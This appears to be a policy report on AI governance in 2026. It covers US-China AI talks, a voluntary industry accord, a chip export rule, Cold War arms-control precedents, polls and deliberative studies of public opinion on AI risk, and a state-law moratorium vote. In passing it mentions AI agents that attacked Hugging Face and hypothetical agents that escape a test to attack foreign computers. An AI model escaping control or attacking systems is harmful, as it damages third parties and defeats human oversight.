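1. Outside evaluators work inside AI companies.
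2. The companies coordinate how fast they advance.
3. Governments cooperate across borders.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. The other two steps are harder because a company that slows down alone loses customers, and competitors that agree to release products more slowly risk breaking antitrust law unless the government allows it. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

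Trump refused, saying that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company that ignored its auditor would risk only embarrassment. Like Amodei's first step, the accord would have outsiders look at what the companies do, but it does nothing to slow the pace of AI development.

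The Chinese government also rejected a slowdown. This is not surprising, because a slowdown on Amodei's terms would keep China in second place, and Chinese officials have long objected to proposals like that. At the Bletchley summit, for example, the Chinese delegate Wu Zhaohui said all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Although neither government would slow down, Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the Beijing meeting led to a Board of Trade to discuss tariffs.

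In Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, and speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News reports that they agreed to sign a military memorandum, but not that they signed it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese company the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the US government would have to decide for itself whether to warn China, and would be more tempted to stay silent the more embarrassing the attack was.

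On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be useful even between rivals, but Bessent was describing a hope, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

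The day after the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called the agreement one of the main achievements of the trip.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with both sides agreeing to use that term | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
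| Incidents, September | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Military AI, November | The two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved | Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control |

The September accounts differ mainly in vocabulary, but the November accounts differ in substance. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), described a proposal by Xi about AI in general, while Bessent described an agreement about war. The two accounts are compatible, because Xi may have made a general proposal and then agreed to something more specific. The official Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip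 row*.

Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways in the same interview, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first promise is stricter. It would forbid a ship's defences from shooting down incoming missiles automatically, which the second would probably allow. It would also forbid a general who had approved an invasion from leaving every target to AI, which the second would allow. AsiaOne mentions other safeguards but does not describe them.

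The Shenzhen understanding has a precedent. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Pravda's *O jadrových zbraniach by nemala rozhodovať umelá inteligencia*, which quotes the White House's statement. The Shenzhen understanding would go further because it covers more than nuclear weapons. But readers can check what Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 against that statement, whereas the public knows the new understanding mainly from a television interview.

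The United States signed two documents about AI that autumn, and China is a party to neither. One was the accord with American companies. In the other, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, promised to protect sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

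### Against "globalist regulation"

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and anything else that would control or stifle AI. In the same speech, he called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

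Xi, the American president's host, wants something close to what the president was rejecting. A year earlier, at the same annual summit, Xi had promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules for AI, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials said it could be based in Shanghai, China's largest city. An American president might reasonably be wary of rules written by a body based in a rival country.

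Trump's speech is consistent with the agreement that Bessent described. A promise between two leaders about their own armies leaves American companies free to build what they like, whereas a global regulator might restrict them. But if Trump will discuss how armies use AI and not how companies develop it, the talks cannot slow its development.

### The chip rule

The Commerce Department issued a new rule on chips on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The department had released the text a few days before. The United States already restricted sales of its best chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could often rent the same chips in another country. The department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power.

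Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a certain amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips a data centre already has, if it starts renting them to Chinese customers. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a calculation by TechCrunch in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips of roughly that power, so the limit is low enough to affect serious developers. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with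 some exceptions for American companies.

The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that officials were split over whether to issue it. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, was therefore negotiating with China about AI while his department restricted China's access to chips. He sees no conflict between the two, because he thinks America's lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models and that keeping humans in charge of weapons has nothing to do with competition.

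China may see it differently, as its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of the summit. Like the earlier controls, the rule could slow Chinese AI and also push China to do without American suppliers. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it can still buy, because it is trying to build its own.

The rule complicates Abiri's account of race framing. The administration considers safety rules a burden, yet it now expects data centre operators on several continents to find out who owns their customers. Race framing can justify a great deal of regulation as long as the regulation is aimed at the rival. The records could also help with arms control, since anyone checking a limit on large training runs would need to know who was using how many chips. For now, they cover customers from China and other restricted countries and serve only American policy.

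### What the agreements of 1963 required

Berkowitz notes that some people compare the AI incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. In June 1963 their governments signed a memorandum that created a direct line, which used teleprinters rather than telephones. The memorandum set out the cable route, a backup radio link and each side's duty to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but it did not require either side to send any. Operators checked the line by exchanging test messages every hour.

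In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests, mainly because they could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered at most three. The negotiators therefore banned the tests that each country could detect from outside the other's territory. Aircraft and ground stations could pick up radioactive debris, and from that October satellites could detect the flash.

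| | What it requires | How each side checks | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Keep the line working and deliver messages promptly | Hourly test messages | Signed memorandum |
| Test-ban treaty, August 1963 | No nuclear tests except underground | Its own sensors, aircraft and satellites | Signed and ratified treaty |
| AI incident channel, September 2026 | Set up a channel, with no public definition of an incident | No method announced | Statements by the two governments |
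| Human involvement, November 2026 | A human takes part in major military decisions | No method announced | Bessent's account of a conversation |

The incident channel resembles the hotline and could be valuable even if neither side ever has to use it. But the hotline did not oblige either country to report an accident. The United States and the Soviet Union added that duty only in 1971, in a separate agreement that specified what they had to report, such as an unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. An equivalent agreement for AI would have to specify, for example, whether a country must report agents that escape a test and attack computers abroad.

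The Shenzhen understanding is much weaker than the test ban. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves traces that drift across borders, but satellites cannot detect whether a person or a program ordered a strike. Even an inspector who examined a weapon could not be sure, because its owner could change the software the next day. The promise may still hold, since generals do not want weapons that act without their permission. A Pentagon directive from 2012 already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The promise is easy to keep but changes little if both armies would have kept humans involved without it.

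The years before the test ban also show how fragile an unverified pause can be. The three nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a long series of tests that it had evidently been preparing for some time. Companies or governments that paused AI development informally would face a similar risk, and would find it harder to tell if someone had resumed.

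The hotline came less than two months before the treaty, which gives some reason to hope that real limits can quickly follow a modest channel. However, the negotiators relied on discussions about how to detect tests that scientists from both sides had begun in 1958. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could be the start of similar work on AI.

The treaty did not end the nuclear arms race. The Soviet arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986, and both countries kept testing underground. But the treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which had worried people around the world. An AI agreement could likewise remove one danger, such as attacks by escaped agents, while the competition continued.

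Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and according to AsiaOne, they will probably discuss its future and the planned tariff cuts there. That may leave little time for AI. A written definition of an AI incident would be a small result, but each government could hold the other to it.

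## What people think about AI risks before and after deliberation

Most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs, and large majorities want rules for it even if the rules slow development. Respondents give these answers without preparation, and the results can shift by 20 points or more when a pollster changes the question. Several studies have therefore given people balanced information and time to discuss it before polling them again. Participants mostly became more willing to accept AI, especially with safeguards, but they were discussing fairly ordinary uses of it.

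### Concern about AI and jobs

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 Americans how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 52% by the following summer, and has hardly changed since.

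*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) shows large changes among young and middle-aged adults, even though the overall average held steady.

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Fear for their careers may explain part of the rise among the young. The share of them who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Employment records also show the clearest sign of harm in this age group, though a poll cannot show that this is what worries them.

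Among all adults, 71% expect fewer jobs and 5% expect more. Someone who thinks AI will eliminate 1% of jobs by 2046 gives the same answer as someone who expects it to eliminate half, so the result does not show that the public shares Amodei's forecast of mass unemployment.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, found a similar shift in opinion. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, and from 36% to 47% among people under 30. Only 27% trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly.

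AI experts are much more hopeful than the public. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by The Next Web (2026), 56% of experts and 17% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The experts know more about the technology, but many also earn their living from it.

### Support for rules

In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 65% of Americans said the government has done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. Even among Republicans, whose president opposes such rules, 53% said too little. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of respondents would make companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.

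Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that more Democrats than Republicans want the government to regulate AI, but Democrats now have less confidence in its ability to do so. Many people also distrust rules written by the industry. In the Verasight poll, 43% said such rules would mainly benefit the companies, and 9% said they would mainly protect the public.

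Survey results differ on whether trust in government is linked to support for restricting AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a 2023 survey, Americans who trusted the government more were more likely to favour slowing AI or banning some kinds of it. A seven-country survey from December 2025 found no such link with support for regulation in general. The difference may come from the countries, the dates or the questions. The questions could matter because a ban gives the government far more power than "regulation" might.

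### Rules when China is in the question

Most Americans are wrong or unsure about which country is ahead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% think China is more advanced, 12% think the United States is, 18% think they are about equal and 33% are not sure. Most estimates put the United States ahead, so fewer than one in five of those who gave a definite answer agreed with them.

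Older people and Republicans are more likely to think it is important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% say this is extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The figures are 54% for Republicans and 34% for Democrats.

Most people who want their country to lead in AI would still keep safety rules, even if those rules slowed development. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall describe a 2025 Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt that wants America to out-compete China. In the survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. But 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and only 9% preferred faster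 development with fewer rules. Support for the rules was nearly as high among Republicans (79%) as among Democrats (88%).

The Gallup question did not mention China, but other polls have. In a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), about eight in ten voters favoured careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In April 2026, Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats and progressive groups, asked 2,702 voters about stricter rules that might give China the lead. A majority still wanted the rules (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less supportive than other voters, but more of them favoured the rules than opposed them.

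An advocate of speed can object that these questions make it easy to favor caution. "Safety" sounds good, and respondents give up nothing by choosing slower development. Gallup also did not say which rules it meant, so someone might have been thinking of a privacy law that would not slow anyone down. No one in the Gallup survey had to choose between, say, a six-month test of every new model and losing the whole American lead. The polls are therefore good evidence that most Americans still want rules despite the race argument, but weak evidence of how long a delay they would accept.

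### How wording changes the answers

Polls on the same topic can produce very different numbers. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, well above Gallup's 39%. The table also includes a June poll of 1,007 likely voters from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so its choice of questions deserves extra scrutiny.

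| Subject | One question | Another question |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 39% say AI does more harm than good, with "equal" as an option (Gallup) | 55% say it will do more harm than good in their own lives (Quinnipiac) |
| Jobs | 71% expect fewer within 20 years, with "not sure" as an option (Pew Research Center) | 79% expect fewer within 10 years (Gallup) |
| American lead | 43% call it extremely or very important (Pew Research Center) | 79% call it important (Vigers and Lall) |
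| Local data centre | 57% would ban it if the alternative is one with no AI rules (AI Policy Institute) | 38% would ban it if the alternative is one with safeguards (AI Policy Institute) |

Much of this disagreement disappears when the full set of answers is considered. Another 34% of Pew's respondents called American leadership somewhat important, which brings the total to 77%, almost the same as Gallup's. The 14% of Pew's respondents who said they were not sure about jobs help explain why more people seem to expect losses in 10 years than in 20. Of those who gave a definite answer, 83% expected fewer jobs. Similarly, 52% of Gallup's respondents said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and some of them would presumably have chosen "more harm" if forced to pick a side.

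In the data-centre question, by contrast, the alternative did change, and 19% of voters evidently objected to the lack of rules more than to the building. In the same poll, voters compared three national policies in pairs. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and beat a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. A temporary ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. A campaigner could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose a ban, or that only 21% did. Together, the three results give a consistent order, with standards first, a ban second and no rules last.

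Some of the institute's other numbers are probably too high. It reports that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but it asked people whether they agreed with a statement, and people tend to agree with such statements, especially if they have never thought about the subject. Its figures by age also differ from Pew's. It found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, while Pew found 55% among all adults under 30. The questions differ, and a poll of 1,007 people includes few young voters, so Pew's larger sample is the better guide to young people's views.

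### Experiments with race messages

Comparing two polls cannot show exactly how a phrase affects people's answers, because the polls also differ in who answered and when. A survey experiment solves this by showing randomly chosen groups different messages and then asking them the same questions.

In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran such an experiment as part of a survey of 2,000 Americans, which they published in 2019 as *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. They told everyone that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. One group read nothing more. The others each read a short news article with one of these messages:

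- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race. On average, people weakly agreed with both, and those who supported one were about as likely as anyone else to support the other. The call to stay ahead of China did not clearly change either answer. The article with Musk's warning reduced support for military investment by about a quarter, while the one with Hawking's appeal had no clear effect.

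These results are old, and attitudes to both AI and China have changed since. The experiment also could not measure how talk of a race affects opinion by itself, because even the group that read no article had just heard that a race was beginning. Measuring that effect would require asking some people without mentioning China. The closest comparison in recent polls is between Gallup and Fox News. Excluding those who were unsure, 10% of Gallup's respondents chose speed when the question did not mention China, compared with about 20% of Fox's when it mentioned "countries like China". This suggests that the race argument may persuade some people, but the questions also differ in other ways.

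On the other side of the debate, America's New Majority Project, a conservative group founded by former House speaker Newt Gingrich, also concluded from an earlier poll that the threat of China leading in AI can soften support for restrictions. It added that, even so, only a minority favored rapid development.

Bullock and colleagues cite an experiment by Tobias Heinrich and Christopher Witko in which messages about AI replacing workers instead increased support for regulation, but only among people who knew more about technology.

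### A choice experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a method that makes it harder to give the respectable answer. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random, and the researchers work out from the choices how much each feature matters. Their proposals had three features:

- The aim is either innovation or safety.
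- Either governments or technology companies are in charge.
- The rules are either national or international.

This gives eight possible proposals (2 × 2 × 2). Suppose someone chooses an international proposal in which companies regulate themselves for safety over a national one for government rules that promote innovation. That choice alone doesn't show which feature persuaded her. But over many thousands of random pairs, the proposals that aim for safety have the same mix of other features as those that aim for innovation. If people choose the safety proposals more often, safety must be the reason.

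The two political scientists surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People chose proposals that aimed for safety 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed for innovation. Exactly half of all proposals were chosen, so the rates were roughly 56% and 44%. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong.

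The 12 points somewhat understate the preference, because in about half of the pairs both proposals would have had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. When the aims differed, people must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time. That is still a much smaller majority than in the Gallup poll. One reason is that both options in the experiment were forms of regulation, and people rated even the less popular features above the midpoint of the scale. Another is that some people click at random when they compare a series of invented policies, which pulls every result towards 50%. The true strength of the preference is probably somewhere between the poll result and the experimental result.

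The US and China lead in AI, so their results are the most relevant to the supposed race. Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but that result could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, Americans had no clear preference, and people in the other five countries preferred international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that citizens of countries that are ahead have less to gain from sharing control. If so, the two publics whose governments would have to agree on a slowdown are among the least enthusiastic about international regulation. Across all seven countries, support for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare.

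Political ideology made no difference to these choices, but people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally cared more about safety. Respondents with high incomes, university degrees and managerial or professional jobs cared less about safety than others did, and people like these make most AI policy.

### How a deliberative poll works

A deliberative poll measures what people would think if they had time to study a question. California 100, a project that ran one on the future of the state, describes most of the usual steps:

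1. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire.
2. The participants read or watch balanced briefing material, which people with opposing views have checked.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups and decide what to ask the experts.
4. Experts who disagree with one another answer their questions.
5. The participants answer the original questionnaire again.
6. A control group, which has not deliberated, answers the questionnaire at both times.

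The control group matters because opinions can change for other reasons. If an AI company announces 10,000 layoffs during the weekend of the event, everyone may become more worried. The effect of deliberation is therefore the change among participants minus the change in the control group:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

For example, if support for a law rises from 40 to 55% among participants and from 40 to 45% in the control group, deliberation added 10 points.

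Some problems remain. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing AI may be more open-minded than those who refuse. The effects of the briefing and the discussion are also hard to separate unless the organisers add a second control group that receives only the briefing. And whoever writes the questions decides what people deliberate about.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which runs many of these polls, held one in October 2025 on the Colorado AI Act. The law covered algorithms that help decide things like who gets a job, a flat or medical treatment, but not chatbots. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that build or use the algorithms.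 Colorado has since replaced the law with a lighter one, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

The number of participants limits what such an event can show about a single state. If participants and controls were polled only once, after the event, the two Colorado groups would have to differ by about 18 points, and the national groups by about 9, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Polling the same people before and after makes the comparison more precise because it removes differences that existed from the start, but with 52 people it could still detect only a large change in Coloradans' opinions.

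### What changed after people deliberated

The clearest result comes from a study by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, which had a control group and asked participants about three government uses of AI: deciding where refugees should live, helping to run a welfare-to-work programme, and deciding on parole. According to *Science and Technology*, a research page from CDDRL, a centre at Stanford, participants became more supportive of AI overall after learning more about how it would be used. Support rose even though these are the sort of decisions people might want to keep away from a machine.

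Stanford also organised a much larger event with Meta, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots in 166 small groups. Each country had a control group. The questions included whether chatbots should seem human and whether people should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. Stanford CDDRL reports that participants viewed AI's effects more positively afterwards, especially those who had known little about AI, and that the views of AI users and non-users grew closer.

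In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents at the Industry-Wide Forum, in which Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of using them for medical or financial tasks. They were open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or had to get their approval before finishing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing.

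The forum and the AI Policy Institute's poll found similar attitudes using very different methods. Support for banning a data centre fell by 19 points when the alternative came with safeguards, and people accepted an agent handling their money if they could stop it before it acted. Many people who seem to oppose AI may oppose using it without any means of control.

People don't always like AI more when they know more about it. In Gallup's survey, the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64 to 70% in two years, while opinions of AI got worse. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who knew more about AI were more supportive of regulating it. People learn different things from reading about layoffs and fake videos than from spending a day on how a parole board might use an algorithm. Participants in the deliberation studies learned about particular uses,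 usually with particular safeguards, and those uses are what they came to view more favorably.

Sponsorship is another reason for caution, because a company that pays for a forum on how its chatbots should behave is unlikely to ask participants whether it should build more powerful ones. Outsiders checked the Industry-Wide Forum's briefing material for balance, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a group that defends civil liberties online. This protects participants from biased information about the questions on the agenda, but it does not add questions that the organisers left out.

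There is some evidence that deliberation has lasting effects. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed more than 500 American voters who had spent a weekend in 2019 discussing five national issues, including immigration and healthcare. About a year later, the participants still differed from a control group in how they voted. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a greater interest in politics. But AI changes much faster than immigration policy, so a considered opinion about AI may go out of date even if people remember what they learned.

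### Letting an AI deliberate instead

Deliberation is slow and expensive, and few people can spend a weekend on every important question. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could deliberate on people's behalf. Most of the team works at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, which has a stake in the answer.

The 746 American participants had to divide a budget among four priorities for AI safety. On privacy, for example, the choices included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. Everybody tried three methods in random order, each on a different topic:

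- In direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other members of the public.
- With a personal agent, an AI interviewed the participant and then argued for her in the debate.
- With a single AI, one system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any debate.

Participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 on a scale of 1 to 10, compared with 6.9 for the personal agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Most preferred to take part themselves. Participants considered the personal agent nearly as fair as direct discussion, and the small difference could be due to chance.

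Anthis and colleagues emphasise that personal agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from the most favourable of their three measures of satisfaction. The same calculation gives 58% for people's direct comparisons of the three methods and 40% for the ratings they gave during the discussions.

People's preference doesn't seem to come from agents misrepresenting them. Participants generally said their agent had represented their opinions accurately, and allowing for differences in accuracy explained almost none of the gap. Nothing else the team measured explained it either, but the written comments offer some clues. One person felt "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another thought the agent had been "steamrolled". People whose agents argued more stubbornly for them were also more favourable to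 having an agent.

People plausibly value taking part for its own sake, as well as for the result. Someone who is present can answer an objection or change her mind. After direct discussion, participants changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. Some of that change may be inconsistency, because the experiment had no group that answered twice without a discussion in between. But the difference between the two methods is evidence that people learn more from a discussion when they take part in it.

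Nobody in the study deliberated with other people, so it does not show that people prefer a citizens' assembly to an agent. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to imagine that choice, the answers split evenly. Some had found it hard to keep up with the AI debaters, and others may dislike arguing with strangers.

Agents would also create new inequalities. In nearly 6,000 simulated debates, the final budget came closer to an invented citizen's wishes when she told her agent to write at length, cooperate less or demand specific numbers. The choice of model also mattered, with agents running on Claude Opus 5 having the most influence and those running on Mistral Large the least. In a real system, people who knew these tricks or could pay for a better model would have more say. Among the human participants, 80% were at least moderately worried about that kind of manipulation. The team recommends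 using agents to extend human participation, not replace it.

### The questions that participants did not get

These studies barely cover the dangers that dominate the debate over AI policy. Participants in the Colorado event discussed AI in the workplace, but the law they considered was about how algorithms treat applicants and employees, not whether there will be enough jobs. At another Stanford event with Meta, described in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*, 550 people in the United States and India were asked about privacy and devices such as smart glasses. Google DeepMind's study comes closer, since its topics concerned AI safety and its simulated debates dealt with biological research and swarms of agents. But the task was to divide a fixed budget among safety measures, which leaves out the choice between safety and speed.

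A small British exercise, the People's Panel on AI, went further. In November 2023, eleven members of the public, chosen to reflect the population, followed the events around the Bletchley summit. They recommended, among other things, a global body to govern AI and training to help people through the changes at work. The panel shows that ordinary people can discuss jobs and international governance in the same week, but with only eleven members and no control group, it cannot show how a country's opinion would change.

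One objection to larger versions is that the subject is too speculative. A balanced briefing is hard to write because experts disagree enormously about the chance of a catastrophe and governments keep some of the evidence about their rivals secret. But people already have views on these matters. When Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, collected the fears of 330 Americans, the prospect of AI getting out of control stood out. If deliberations leave the subject out, people will still form opinions about it, but without hearing the other side.

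People have also deliberated about a technology that could cause a disaster. In 2017, 471 South Koreans spent about a month studying whether their country should finish two half-built nuclear reactors. Support for finishing them rose from 37 to 60%, and opposition rose from 28 to 40%, because more than a third had been undecided at the start. Deliberation on AI catastrophe might likewise leave people more divided and better informed, but the studies of parole and chatbots don't show which side would gain more.

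The race argument would be easier to test, because many people start out mistaken about the facts. Organisers could ask a random sample of people how much delay they would accept for safety testing, then brief them on who is ahead and by how much, and let them question people who disagree about whether China is racing. Some might accept a longer delay after learning that America leads, while others might want a shorter one after learning that the lead is only a few months.

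## Whether public pressure and deliberation change policy

Public pressure has so far been more effective at blocking AI policies and projects than at starting new ones. It helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, and it has kept data centres out of dozens of American towns. There is much less evidence that citizens' panels have shaped what governments or companies do about AI.

People who neither govern nor run an AI company can influence decisions in four main ways:

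1. Elections: politicians do what voters want because they fear losing their seats.
2. Local refusal: residents block a project that needs their town's permission.
3. Formal bodies: a group chosen by lot advises a government that has promised to answer.
4. Companies: a firm asks people how its AI should behave and follows their advice.

It is often hard to tell whether the public caused a decision, because those in charge may have wanted to make it anyway. The evidence is most convincing when they wanted something else. In 2017, 471 South Korean citizens studied whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned to scrap the reactors but promised to respect the citizens' advice, and when they backed the reactors, he let construction resume. Few cases involving AI show the public's influence as clearly.

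| Route | It worked | It did not | Evidence that the public was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | The Senate refused to block state AI laws in 2025 | The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s never got its freeze | Indirect, because governors and campaign groups did most of the pushing |
| Local refusal | Ohio towns banned large data centres in 2026 | Memphis residents could not stop xAI's data centre | Strong, because the vote was the decision |
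| Formal bodies | An Irish assembly led to the 2018 abortion referendum | Belgium's 2024 panel on AI had no visible effect on law | Fairly strong for Ireland's decision to hold a vote |
| Companies | Anthropic gave Claude a principle that came from the public | Meta's forums led to no change that outsiders can easily trace | Strong for Anthropic, but for one principle |

### The Senate's 99 to 1 vote

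In 2025 Ted Cruz tried to use Trump's budget bill to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. States that went on regulating would have lost federal money for broadband and AI. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. Cruz offered Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and musicians. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that campaigners found what they considered a loophole in the exemptions. Blackburn withdrew her support, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

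The margin makes the result look more certain than it was. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, quote a children's advocate who said that only hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so four of them could defeat the ban if every Democrat opposed it. Once it was going to lose, other Republicans had little reason to go on record in its favour, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

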